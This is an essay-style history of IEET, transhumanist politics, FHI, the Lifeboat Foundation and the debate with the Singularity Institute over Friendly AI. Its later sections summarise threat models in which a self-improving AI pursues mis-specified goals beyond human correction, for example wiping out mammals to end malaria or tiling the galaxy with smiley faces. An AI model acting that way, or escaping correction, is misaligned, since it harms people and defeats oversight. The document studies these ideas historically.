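# The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and the existential-risk organizations

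## What IEET is and where it came from

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) is a small US non-profit think tank that studies the ethics and politics of new technologies, especially those that alter the human body and mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded it in the mid-2000s, and Hughes still leads it. Bostrom also founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford that ran from 2005 to 2024 and did much to make the risks of artificial intelligence a recognized subject. IEET shared people and publications with some of the organizations concerned with human survival, and argued with others about how dangerous AI was and whether governments could do anything about it. Those arguments go back to a political division among transhumanists that predates IEET.

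### Transhumanism and the World Transhumanist Association

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, called it a loosely defined movement interested in both existing technologies, such as genetic engineering, and anticipated ones, such as molecular nanotechnology. Transhumanists typically regard ageing, disease and involuntary death as problems that science could solve.

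In the 1990s much of the movement was libertarian. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, traced this to the Extropy Institute, which Max More and T.O. Morrow set up in California in 1992, four years after they started the journal *Extropy*. One of More's founding principles was "spontaneous order", the belief that free markets create order and the state hinders it. In a poll of the group's email list in early 2002, 56% of respondents chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance" as their politics. By then More had softened his principles and argued that they were compatible with several kinds of liberal society. Hughes was a political opponent of the extropians, but *Extropy Institute Closes*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, similarly described the institute as having many libertarian supporters, though no official political philosophy.

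Hughes also reported that people on the list occasionally suggested a new technology might cause a catastrophe, but others generally dismissed the danger as easy to remedy or acceptable given the rewards.

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 (Hughes dates Bostrom's first organizing to 1997). It was a membership body that tolerated a wider range of political views than the extropians did, and it took the name Humanity+ in about 2009. Its founders wanted academic recognition and started a scholarly journal. They also drafted a Transhumanist Declaration, with help from More and other extropians, and published a first version in 1999. Its fifth article warns that needless prohibitions could keep people from the benefits of technology, and also that advanced technologies could play a part in a war or accident that wiped out all intelligent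 life. The association's programme thus included concern about extinction some years before IEET existed.

### The founding of IEET

Sources differ by a year on when IEET began. Most give 2004, when Bostrom and Hughes incorporated it. IEET's October 2005 newsletter also gives 2004, and it welcomed back seven fellows alongside five new ones, so an earlier group must already have served (IEET, 2005). According to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*, IEET took over the association's journal in November 2004 and renamed it the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. However, in a November 2016 letter to supporters, Hughes wrote that "we" had started the institute eleven years earlier, which points to 2005 (IEET, 2016). The 2004 date is better supported, since the newsletter was written soon after the founding and Hughes was looking back over a decade.

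Hughes gave two reasons in that letter for having a body separate from the association. First, it would gather transhumanists who agreed that there should be democratic governments that provide public goods, and who would therefore spend less time fighting each other over politics. Second, because its name did not include "transhumanism", intellectuals who were not transhumanists could take part without the movement's stigma and internal quarrels.

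Hughes wrote this account in retrospect, while proposing to make IEET more openly political. The 2005 newsletter stated IEET's purpose more neutrally, as supporting thinkers who examined the social implications of scientific advances, "especially human enhancement technologies". But there is some early evidence for the first reason. The same newsletter carried the call for papers for IEET's first conference, on enhancement and human rights, at Stanford Law School in May 2006. IEET described "absolute prohibition" and "total laissez-faire" in the call as ideological extremes and invited papers on what lay between them. The early fellows also included Dale Carrico, a lecturer at Berkeley who emphatically did not consider himself a transhumanist, which fits the second reason.

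The separation was far from complete. Hughes was executive director of both organizations, and Bostrom, the association's co-founder, chaired IEET in its early years. In the newsletter, Hughes thanked a new assistant director for working through three years of the association's unfinished business and advertised the association's annual conference in Helsinki next to IEET's own. A reader in 2005 might reasonably have taken IEET for the association's policy arm. Hughes later described the original plan as a left-of-centre think tank "working in tandem" with the association.

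### The technoprogressive position

IEET soon adopted the word "technoprogressive" for its position that emerging technologies can liberate people if governments regulate them for safety and everyone has fair access to them. In *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement*, Hughes (2009) quoted a fuller definition from Carrico, who held that technological developments can and should be emancipatory "so long as they are regulated by legitimate democratic and accountable authorities" who ensure that the people affected share the costs, risks and benefits fairly.

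Technoprogressives and transhumanists overlap, but neither group includes all of the other. In *What is a Technoprogressive?*, written for IEET's readers, Treder (2009) noted that some transhumanists are technoprogressive and others are not even progressive. Carrico, conversely, was a technoprogressive who rejected transhumanism.

Hughes set out the differences on a political map. He argued that twentieth-century politics had two main axes. The economic axis concerned welfare, taxes, trade unions and business regulation, and the cultural axis concerned religion, civil liberties and the rights of women and minorities. Disputes over biotechnology have added a third axis, which he called biopolitics, with supporters of human enhancement at one end and "bioconservatives" at the other. Technoprogressives are at the progressive end of all three. Libertarian transhumanists differ from them only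 on economics, and left-wing bioconservatives only on enhancement.

On this view, technoprogressives can work with libertarians to oppose a ban on a treatment, and with left-wing critics to support a public health system that would provide it. Carrico did not accept that the third axis was separate, and saw no case for tactical alliances with either group.

Anti-ageing medicine is a practical example of the disagreement with libertarians. Hughes wanted public investment in the research, thorough and independent safety regulation, and effective treatments provided through Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, or its successor. He would have decided what a basic health plan should cover by comparing treatments' cost per quality-adjusted life year, a measure combining length and quality of life, regardless of whether they counted as therapy or enhancement. In *Left Transhumanism*,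 a Technoprogressive Hub podcast conversation, Hughes recalled that people in the association began to talk about seasteading, which means building self-governing settlements at sea. He objected that longevity treatments should be for everyone, "not just people who fly to an offshore island with unregulated medicine".

Hughes also made a strategic argument. He wrote in 2002 that libertarian transhumanists cared only about individual liberty, so they had little to offer people who worried that new technologies would be unsafe or would go only to the rich. He argued that a movement that ignored those worries could not win mass support. In *Democratic Transhumanism* (2006), he added that transhumanists needed to value solidarity as well as liberty, and that regulation had a legitimate role, although he was open to replacing the state if something better came along.

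Enforcement is the weak point, as Hughes partly acknowledged. Patients already travel abroad for treatments that their own countries restrict, and he pointed out that national restrictions therefore fall on the poor, who cannot afford the journey. He called this a major challenge for progressives in particular. It is an argument against the bans that bioconservatives want, but it also applies to the strict safety rules that technoprogressives favor. A libertarian could fairly ask what those rules would achieve without international agreement.

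### The surveys of the association's members

Hughes surveyed the association's members on their politics in 2003, 2005 and 2007, and later reported that left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians combined by two to one. *Politics of the WTA* (Hughes, 2006), a message to the extropians' email list, gives the figures for the first two surveys. The table below totals them using his groupings. The columns don't sum to exactly 100 because of rounding.

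| Group | Labels that members chose | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarians | Libertarian, European liberal, anarcho-capitalist, Randian/Objectivist, minarchist | 23% | 22% |
| Socialists | Libertarian socialist, democratic socialist, left anarchist, communist | 14% | 17% |
| Progressives | Progressive, Green, social democrat, US-style liberal, radical | 21% | 21% |
| Moderates | Moderate | 7% | 8% |
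| Conservatives | Christian Democrat, conservative, far right | 4% | 2% |
| Future-oriented | "Upwinger" or advocate of a future political system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | Other | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | Not political | 15% | 12% |

Socialists and progressives together made up 35% in 2003 and 38% in 2005, while libertarians and conservatives made up 27% and 24%. The ratio was therefore about 1.3 to 1 in the first survey and 1.6 to 1 in the second, well short of two to one. In his 2009 chapter, Hughes made the narrower claim that progressives outnumbered libertarians alone by two to one, but the 2005 figures give about 1.7 to 1.

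The percentages depend heavily on how one sorts the labels. Hughes counted European liberals as libertarians, and without them the libertarian share in 2005 drops from 22% to 15%. His emphasis also varied with his purpose. In 2006, answering people who called the association socialist, he stressed that the whole left made up less than 40% of members. When he wanted to show that support for enhancement was compatible with egalitarian politics, he stressed the left's lead over libertarians. Both statements are consistent with the left being the largest bloc but not a majority.

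Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, reported more than 1,100 responses to the early surveys and said that the respondents roughly matched the membership in the share living in the United States (45%). But the respondents were volunteers, so politically active members may be over-represented.

The association released the third survey in January 2008. By Hughes's count, 16% of respondents called themselves technoprogressive, only a few years after the word came into use. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008), a critical post for the Center for Genetics and Society, noted that nine in ten respondents were male, almost a third expected emerging technologies to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040", and only 46% believed that humans and posthumans could live together in one society. Reynolds concluded that many members were happy to promote technologies they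 expected to do great harm. That goes too far, because a person can expect an upheaval and work to make it less harmful, and some respondents may have taken "cataclysmic" to mean little more than "sudden and very large". But the answers show that dramatic expectations were common among the people IEET drew on.

IEET's own readers were further to the left. More than 400 answered its 2013 survey, and 48% of them called themselves technoprogressive. Almost all of those technoprogressives also chose a left-wing label.

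### The five programmes

In its early years IEET divided its work into five programmes:

- **The Longevity Dividend.** This is the argument that slowing ageing would pay for itself in part, because people who stay healthy longer need less care and can go on working. IEET's *Technoprogressive Ideology*, a statement on its website, adds a moral claim: twenty more healthy years are worth as much in a person's second century as in the first.
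- **Rights of the person.** IEET argued that rights should belong to persons, whether or not they are human, which could include great apes, dolphins and some future machines. The programme also covered reproductive and disability rights and the right to alter one's own body.
- **Popular culture.** Fellows criticized films, television and fiction that treated new technology simply as a menace, and encouraged writers to imagine more complicated futures.
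- **Catastrophic risk.** The subject here was technology both as a source of catastrophes and as a means of preventing them.
- **Cyborg Buddha.** Hughes started this project in 2005 with Mike LaTorra and George Dvorsky, a Canadian futurist and science writer, to study how neurotechnologies might affect moral behaviour and spiritual life.

Risk was one of five subjects, and the other four were mainly about the benefits of technology and who should have them. Hughes later admitted that the list would have suited an organization with a budget of several million dollars, whereas IEET had "a couple of tens of thousands of dollars a year".

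A *global catastrophic risk* is a threat of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. An *existential risk* is a threat of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide dictatorship that no one could ever overthrow might count as existential even if it killed few people.

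Hughes entered this field because he thought nobody was working on part of it. In a 2016 letter, he wrote that hundreds of organizations already worked on nuclear proliferation, biosecurity and asteroids, but that they ignored future threats that seemed improbable, including those from emerging technologies. He proposed in the same letter to give up the separate programme, although IEET still lists reducing catastrophic risks among its aims.

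IEET's programme was far from settled at the start. On April 19, 2006, Dvorsky, who now chairs its board, published a proposal that he had put to the institute after talking with Hughes about possible policy positions. He began with the argument of Bostrom and others that humanity was acquiring technologies likely to cause catastrophes, perhaps even extinction. He added, crediting Stephen Hawking and the FHI researcher Anders Sandberg among others, that a single disaster could wipe out a species confined to one planet. Because some disasters would be impossible to foresee or control, he argued, IEET should also support work that would help humanity and other valuable parts of life on Earth survive them. His list included space colonies, the settlement of Mars, gene banks, off-planet wildlife preserves, sealed artificial biospheres and refuges deep underground.

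Dvorsky worried that his idea might fall outside IEET's mandate, or seem overdramatic and too close to science fiction. He joked about the scene in *Dr. Strangelove* in which officials plan to survive a nuclear war in mineshafts with ten women to every man. But he argued that IEET was meant to be a think tank and should be able to consider grim or extreme ideas, and he asked for comments.

The worry about the mandate was fair, because refuges and colonies respond specifically to existential risk. They might preserve the species, but they would do almost nothing for the billions of people a catastrophe would kill, while prevention would help both. The proposal also left out the questions a technoprogressive would normally ask first, such as who would pay for a refuge and who would get a place in it. Hughes did not mention colonies or refuges when he reviewed the programme in 2016.

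## The Future of Humanity Institute and the Lifeboat Foundation: shared people, publications and conferences

IEET had little money of its own, and much of its work on catastrophic risk involved other organizations. Its closest ties were with FHI, which Bostrom directed while he chaired IEET's board. IEET also ran an event with the Lifeboat Foundation, a Nevada non-profit that promotes technical defences against threats to human survival.

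### Bostrom's double role

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with a grant from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist. The money was enough to employ a few people for three years. One of the first hires was Anders Sandberg. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes him as a fellow member of the extropians' online community, which Bostrom had joined in the 1990s. FHI therefore drew on the same movement as IEET, although it belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty.

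In their early years the two institutes also studied much the same things. According to FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), the institute's first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, which ran from 2006 to 2008. FHI then focused on enhancement and other transformative technologies, catastrophic risks, and methods for thinking about very uncertain questions. IEET had programmes on enhancement and catastrophic risk. The main difference was that FHI's staff felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognize, while IEET could publish opinion pieces and take political positions.

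Bostrom held both posts for six years. On December 16, 2011, Hughes (2011) announced in *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012* that Bostrom was stepping down as chair and would become a Senior Fellow. Hughes explained that Bostrom had for years had "more than enough on his hands" at FHI, and that IEET had implored him to stay as long as he did. He added that IEET looked forward to promoting Bostrom's work, especially his forthcoming work on superintelligence (machines far more capable than people) and its catastrophic risks.

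Nothing in the announcement suggests a quarrel. FHI was changing direction at the time. Its work on enhancement had begun to wind down by 2010, and in January 2011 it held its first conference explicitly about AI, where Bostrom's colleagues passed round an early manuscript of his book. He had also given up the chair of the World Transhumanist Association in 2009. He was probably short of time partly because his interests had moved away from the subjects he shared with IEET.

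It is uncertain when Bostrom stopped being a Senior Fellow. IEET's *Nick Bostrom ranked 15th in Prospect Magazine's top world thinkers* (2014) includes a biography that mentions his appointment as Senior Fellow and does not indicate that it had ended. In August 2015 IEET published a notice under Bostrom's name, *IEET Fellows and Affiliate Scholars Receive AI Safety Grants* (2015), which gives two other grant winners their IEET titles but calls Bostrom only "IEET co-founder". IEET's undated current list, *Senior Fellows*, does not include him. The title had therefore probably lapsed by August 2015, though the evidence is thin, since the notice may have used "co-founder" because it is more impressive.

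### Shared publications

Bostrom published his founding paper on existential risk, *Existential Risks: Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards*, in 2002. In it he defined the term and introduced differential technological development, the principle that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing down the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them.

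Sandberg cites the paper as appearing in volume 9 of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. IEET later published that journal, but in 2002 IEET did not yet exist and the World Transhumanist Association was the publisher. (By the journal's own history, it took that name only in November 2004, so either later citations use the name for an older issue or the history dates the change too late.) The paper also predates FHI, which listed it among its key papers in its closing statement but marked it "pre-FHI". Both institutes inherited the idea from Bostrom's earlier work in the transhumanist movement.

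The clearest collaboration in print was *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay collection that Oxford University Press published in 2008. It came out of one of FHI's research programmes, and the astronomer Martin Rees wrote the foreword. Bostrom edited it with Milan Ćirković, an astrophysicist in Belgrade whom IEET had just made a fellow, so both editors held positions at IEET when the book appeared. Hughes contributed a chapter on how millennialism, the expectation that the world is about to be completely transformed, biases people's thinking about the future. Sandberg counts the book among FHI's main early achievements and credits it and that summer's conference with bringing a field of study together. Hughes was therefore part of that field from the start, though he criticized some of its habits of thought.

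IEET's journal later carried papers from a conference on existential threats in Montenegro, which both Hughes and Sandberg attended.

### The Oxford conference, July 2008

FHI held its conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford's Saïd Business School from July 17 to 20, 2008. Bostrom and Ćirković organized it, and many of the speakers had written chapters of the book.

Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) lists topics including nuclear terrorism, supernovae, asteroids and comets, pandemics, biotechnology, nanotechnology, climate change, biodiversity loss and social collapse. Other sessions covered the biases that affect people's judgement of such risks, and what insurers could do to measure and reduce them. AI is not on the list, although Sandberg recalls that it was discussed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence,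 a research group concerned mainly with the dangers of superhuman machines, also spoke. AI had a small place in the programme, even though the institute that ran it later became best known for its work on AI.

Two people from IEET gave talks. Hughes presented the argument of his chapter, and FHI's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* identified him as IEET's executive director. Mike Treder, an IEET fellow, gave a talk with Chris Phoenix on molecular manufacturing, the proposed use of tiny machines to build products from individual molecules. Treder and Phoenix ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small organization that studied the technology's effects.

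Relations were friendly. Hughes (2008), in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford*, described four days of happy discussion of "mega-risk" and joked that the most dangerous thing anyone did was go punting with Bostrom, who was so competitive that he nearly tipped them into the river. Hughes ended by announcing a follow-on event in California.

### The Mountain View seminar, November 2008

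The follow-on event was a one-day seminar, *Global Catastrophic Risks: Building a Resilient Civilization*, at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View on November 14. IEET organized it with the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and the Lifeboat Foundation. The organizers strongly encouraged participants to read the FHI book beforehand. A larger futurist meeting, Convergence 08, opened at the same museum the next day. IEET co-sponsored it with the Singularity Institute, the World Transhumanist Association and the libertarian Reason Foundation.

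The conference programme changed after it was advertised. In October, Lifeboat Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) listed Bostrom and William Potter, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, as speakers. Neither is among the speakers in IEET's *Reports from Global Catastrophic Risks conference in Mountain View CA* (2008), and Sandberg gave the opening keynote. The table below follows IEET's list.

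| Speaker | Position | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anders Sandberg | FHI, Oxford | Overview of the risks and a caution about estimating them |
| Jamais Cascio | IEET fellow; Institute for the Future | How to make civilization resilient (two talks) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute | Cognitive biases in judging risk |
| Martin Hellman | Emeritus professor, Stanford | The risk of nuclear deterrence failing |
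| Bruce Damer | DigitalSpace | Asteroids, comets and the space programme |
| Mike Treder | Center for Responsible Nanotechnology; IEET fellow | Dangers of nanotechnology and its uses for resilience |
| Tad Hogg | Hewlett Packard | Surveillance with networks of tiny sensors |
| Alan Goldstein | Industrial Nanobiotechnology | The "A-Prize" and the race to "break the carbon barrier" |
| J. Storrs Hall | Author of *Beyond AI* | Control of the climate with nanotechnology |
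| George Dvorsky | IEET director | Political extremism |
| James Hughes | IEET executive director | Stronger transnational governance |

People from the IEET gave five of the twelve talks. No one spoke as a representative of Lifeboat, which may only have helped organize and publicize the event.

The organizers did not define "resilient civilization" precisely. Ordinarily, a resilient society is one that can keep functioning through a severe shock and recover. In its biography of Cascio, who gave the two talks on the theme, IEET associates resilience with openness, transparency and flexibility. But the seminar also covered ways to prevent disasters, such as spotting asteroids in time and reducing the chance of nuclear war, so the phrase seems to have meant preparation in general.

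Dvorsky and Hughes treated catastrophe partly as a political subject. Before the event, Dvorsky outlined his talk in *Goin' to California for a pair of conferences* (2008). He planned to examine how the threat of catastrophe might encourage extremist movements, and how these might erode democratic institutions, cause a catastrophe or become an existential risk themselves. He also allowed that extremism might help to prevent a disaster or aid recovery from one. This is more open-minded than one might expect from a think tank committed to democracy. Hughes's subject was transnational governance, IEET's usual answer to problems too large for one country.

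Resilience has a practical advantage, because people can store food or build strong public institutions without knowing which disaster is coming. But it is much better suited to global catastrophes than to existential ones. Strong institutions could help the survivors of a pandemic or a nuclear war, but they would be useless if nobody survived, and they might not help against a hostile machine that could outwit everyone running them. At FHI, Sandberg and two colleagues also took up resilience in a 2020 paper, which treated it as one of three layers of defense against human extinction, alongside prevention and response.

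### The Lifeboat Foundation

Eric Klien founded the Lifeboat Foundation in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, he had previously started the Atlantis Project, which aimed to develop a floating city in the Caribbean. Hughes objected to similar offshore settlements when people in the World Transhumanist Association proposed them.

The foundation organizes its work into programmes, many of which it calls shields. In August 2006 it launched the first four (BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats), as KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006) reported. It announced eleven more at the same time, from an AsteroidShield to an AntimatterShield against "antimatter-based annihilation". Its spokesman, Philippe Van Nedervelde, said the programmes filled a gap because governments and corporations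 "only think short term". Hughes gave a similar reason for IEET's own catastrophic-risk programme, though he complained about other risk organizations.

Lifeboat's strategy is to speed up the development of defensive technologies, such as new ways to fight viruses, and to build self-sustaining space colonies in case those defences fail. This is close to what Dvorsky had proposed to IEET in April 2006, four months before Lifeboat launched Space Habitats. It also resembles the half of Bostrom's principle of differential technological development that concerns accelerating protection. Lifeboat says less about slowing dangerous technologies, but does not rule it out. In its mission statement, as reproduced in LittleSis' *Lifeboat Foundation*, it accepts that people might sometimes give up a technical capability in the public interest, and objects to the US government publishing the recipe for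 the 1918 flu virus online.

The foundation is best known for the size of its advisory boards. An early announcement put the number of advisers at 200. Lifeboat Foundation (2011) reported 26 programmes and 1,500 members on 38 sub-boards in August of that year, and membership has since passed 3,000. Advisers have included five Nobel laureates, among them the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the novelist Wole Soyinka.

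At least one person belonged to both organizations. The University of Gothenburg's *Christian Munthe joins the scientific advisory board of The Lifeboat Foundation* lists the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, an IEET fellow, as a member of Lifeboat's board. Lifeboat had thousands of advisers, so some overlap with a group as well connected as IEET's fellows was likely. Caplan's membership is therefore weak evidence of cooperation, and the joint seminar is better evidence.

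It is also hard to tell how much the advisers did. Lifeboat maintained that its advisers, unlike those on most advisory boards, gave "action as well as words" by writing reports, organizing events, donating money and developing programmes. The journalist Ashlee Vance, quoted in Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation*, found it "unclear how far along any of these projects is". Reports and discussion forums are real contributions, but they are far from a working shield against asteroids or engineered viruses.

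### Friendly AI as a shield

In *AIShield*, Bach, Berleant, Potapov and other members of the Lifeboat Foundation's scientific advisory board summed up their position on AI as "The best defense against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI." Friendly AI was the Singularity Institute's term for a superhuman AI designed from the start to have goals that are good for people. Lifeboat supported the institute's proposal, and Lifeboat's advisers also wanted such machines to have empathy.

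Bach and colleagues distinguished three ways in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can, might do great harm:

- **Malevolent goals.** A dictatorship, for example, might build an AGI to serve its own purposes.
- **Rebellion.** A machine with human-like emotions might turn on its makers. The authors thought this unlikely, because human drives are a product of evolution and designers would have no reason to copy them.
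- **Unintended consequences.** A machine might pursue a good goal by terrible means. An AGI told to eradicate malaria might do so by eradicating all mammals.

The authors considered the third danger the most important, and the malaria example explains it well. But other parts of the programme fit together badly. They wrote that the first AGI was unlikely to be friendly, since most developers were not trying to make it so, and that people would have little ability to counter a superhuman one. If both claims are true, a friendly machine might arrive too late to defend anyone. They also advised giving AGIs equal rights, arguing that machines treated as slaves would be less inclined to respect our rights later. That advice assumes AGIs would have a human-like sense of fairness or resentment, but the authors also argued that designers were unlikely to give an AGI human emotions.

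A better argument for machine rights is that a machine able to suffer would deserve protection whether or not it could retaliate. IEET took roughly this position in its programme on the rights of the person. The two organizations could therefore agree on how to treat intelligent machines, but for different reasons.

### Technical defences and public policy

IEET and Lifeboat differed more over what governments should do. IEET wanted democratic governments to regulate technologies for safety, and Hughes argued in his talk at Mountain View for stronger institutions above the nation state. Lifeboat put more trust in scientists to build defences in time.

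In 2011, Lifeboat announced that its 1,500th adviser was John McGinnis, a professor of constitutional law at Northwestern University, and featured a summary of his paper *Accelerating AI*, which argues against regulation. McGinnis argued that competing states could not effectively ban or regulate AI, because each could gain a military advantage by ignoring the restrictions. Even within one country, he argued, it would be very hard to stop individuals from doing the research. He concluded that governments should instead support AI that follows principles of friendliness, which might help prevent less friendly machines from emerging.

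This is a serious objection to IEET's position, and it resembles the problem Hughes had acknowledged with medical treatments, where patients can travel to a country with looser rules. But McGinnis assumed a world of competing sovereign states, which Hughes proposed to change. Their main disagreement is over whether states would ever accept strong transnational control of a militarily useful technology. McGinnis's alternative has a similar weakness, since subsidizing friendly AI at home does not stop a rival from building something else. It would work only if the friendly AI came first and was powerful enough to restrain the others.

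The contrast was never complete. McGinnis wanted active government support for research, Lifeboat accepted some restrictions on dangerous knowledge, and Dvorsky had asked IEET to support colonies and refuges. FHI moved towards public policy after Bostrom stepped down as IEET's chair. In 2015 it won $1.5 million to set up a research centre with Cambridge that would develop AI policies for governments and industry. In the proposal, which IEET reprinted in its grants notice, FHI gave two warnings that Hughes could have agreed with: that "unregulated and unconstrained development" could be dangerous, and that safety strategies might take decades to put in place.

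### FHI's later history and closure

By then AI had become FHI's main subject. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI grew until he made it a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which became a bestseller. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up an AI governance programme there. It became the institute's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to operate independently. At its peak, just before the Covid-19 pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

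The philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024. Bostrom has since founded a non-profit called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

FHI's staff mainly blamed bureaucracy. They calculated that getting one small grant paid into their account had taken 308 emails after both the funder and the university had approved it. Ough also found criticism of FHI from former staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also conceded that FHI had not invested enough in university politics.

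The faculty's side is harder to judge, because its chair declined to comment and the university gave Ough only a general statement. The former staff are easy to believe about FHI's own failings, since they had little reason to invent them, but their accounts don't establish whether those failings justified closing the institute.

Sandberg's final report runs to more than 90 pages and mentions neither IEET nor Lifeboat by name. Its closest references are a photograph of Hughes at the 2008 conference, captioned without his affiliation, and a footnote citing Bostrom's 2002 paper in what became IEET's journal. Sandberg warned that his history was incomplete, but he included other partners and called Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk a "sibling" institute. This suggests that IEET mattered little to FHI's work, at least as Sandberg remembered it. But he also left out the World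 Transhumanist Association, and so omitted most of the organized transhumanism from which Bostrom came.

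## The dispute with the Singularity Institute over AI risk

IEET and the Singularity Institute shared events and speakers in 2008. But Hughes thought the Singularity Institute's plans for AI had more in common with religion than with policy. IEET also published a writer who argued that the Singularity Institute's best-known disaster scenarios were self-contradictory.

### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

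Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The original name refers to the *singularity*, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described in 1993 as the point when machines smarter than people make the future impossible to predict. People who expect this soon and centre their plans on it are often called Singularitarians.

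The Singularity Institute worried most about an AI that could improve its own design. Such a machine might become far more capable than its makers, and it would then pursue whatever goals they had given it, including any mistakes in those goals. Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes one of Yudkowsky's examples, in which programmers train an AI to treat smiling faces as a sign of human happiness. The AI behaves well while it is weak, but once it is powerful, it fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces because its code classifies them as smiles.

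The Singularity Institute held that programmers had to get the machine's goals right in advance, because nobody would be able to correct it later. This was the aim of Friendly AI. The institute also hoped, as Lifeboat did, that such a machine would protect humanity from dangerous ones, and Hughes objected to this hope in particular.

### Hughes's comparison with millennialism

Hughes set out his general argument in *Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008), his chapter for the FHI book. He found the expectation of an imminent new world in Christianity, Buddhism, Islam and revolutionary Marxism, and in forecasts about technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, predicted a singularity in 2045, after which people who had lived long enough could merge with superhuman machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec warned that faster minds might consume anyone who stayed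 too long on "slow Earth", a fate Hughes compared to damnation for late adopters.

Hughes named four biases that tend to accompany such beliefs. Utopians are too optimistic and apocalyptics too pessimistic. Fatalists think nothing people do can change the outcome. Messianists believe that a particular person, group or project has a unique role in saving the world. In his view, all four underestimate what people could achieve through politics.

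He did not think such feelings were always mistaken or harmful. Fear was entirely reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis, he wrote, and anxiety about the "millennium bug" helped get old software repaired before 2000. He also said he was not testing whether the forecasts were accurate.

The chapter does not mention Yudkowsky or the Singularity Institute. Hughes (2012) applied the argument to them four years later in *The politics of transhumanism and the techno‐millennial imagination, 1626–2030*, an article for the religion and science journal *Zygon*. He wrote that the earlier chapter had classed them as the "messianic" version of Singularitarianism, though it had done so only by implication. He called the plan for a protective AI a form of magical thinking, in which a small and almost monastic group would build a god to rescue everyone. He also thought the plan suited libertarians, on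 the reasoning that if governments are too slow and stupid to prevent a catastrophe, only a few programmers can.

### Replies to the comparison

A forecast can resemble a religious prophecy and still be true. An astronomer who found a large asteroid heading for Earth would, like a prophet, be predicting destruction from the sky. Human-level machines seem much more plausible now than they did in 2008 because of progress in AI, and studying medieval prophets could not have settled whether they were possible.

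The resemblance is at most a reason to look for bias, and some of the evidence Hughes cited helps with that. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had noticed that most predictions of "electronic transcendence" fell within the predictor's own expected lifespan, which suggests wishful thinking. That is a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's dates, but a weaker objection to someone who expects machines to kill everybody, since few people want that to happen.

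Critics still compare fears of AI to failed prophecies. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) sets them beside a list of past dates for the end of the world. However, the record of failed prophecies is less informative than it looks. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims* points out that nobody can look back on a history in which humanity died out, and so any list of extinction forecasts compiled by survivors will consist entirely of failures. The essay uses this point against existential-risk researchers, since nobody can check their estimates in the ordinary way. Both sides should probably be less confident as a result.

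Singularitarians replied that they relied on evidence, that the outcome was uncertain and depended on human choices, and that believers would get no special reward. A Friendly AI was supposed to benefit everyone, including people who had thought the idea was foolish. Yudkowsky made a related argument at the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford, where he and Hughes both spoke about errors of judgement. According to the conference's *Lecture Abstracts*, he argued that people could land on the Moon only after they stopped treating it as "a wondrous tale to be told" and saw it as an engineering goal. He wanted them to think about catastrophes the same way.

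In 2015, IEET published an essay contrasting the study of extinction with religion, on the grounds that Christianity and Islam leave no room for human extinction because they teach that souls survive and that God will remake the world. But not every believer responds to prophecy passively. In *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, Cannon (2008) welcomed Hughes's chapter from a Mormon point of view and suggested reading prophecies of disaster as warnings to act on.

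These replies answer the charge of fatalism well, but the charge of messianism less well. Hughes's description of a messianist closely fits someone who believes that the future depends on human choices and that a few researchers will make the choices that matter. Whether that belief is a bias depends on whether the first superhuman AI would be powerful enough to control what came after it, and whether a small team could make it safe. If the answer to both is yes, the team really would be that important. Hughes assumed the answer was no without arguing for it in much detail. The phrase "magical thinking" is also too strong, because the institute treated Friendly AI as an unsolved research problem.

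### The neglect of policy

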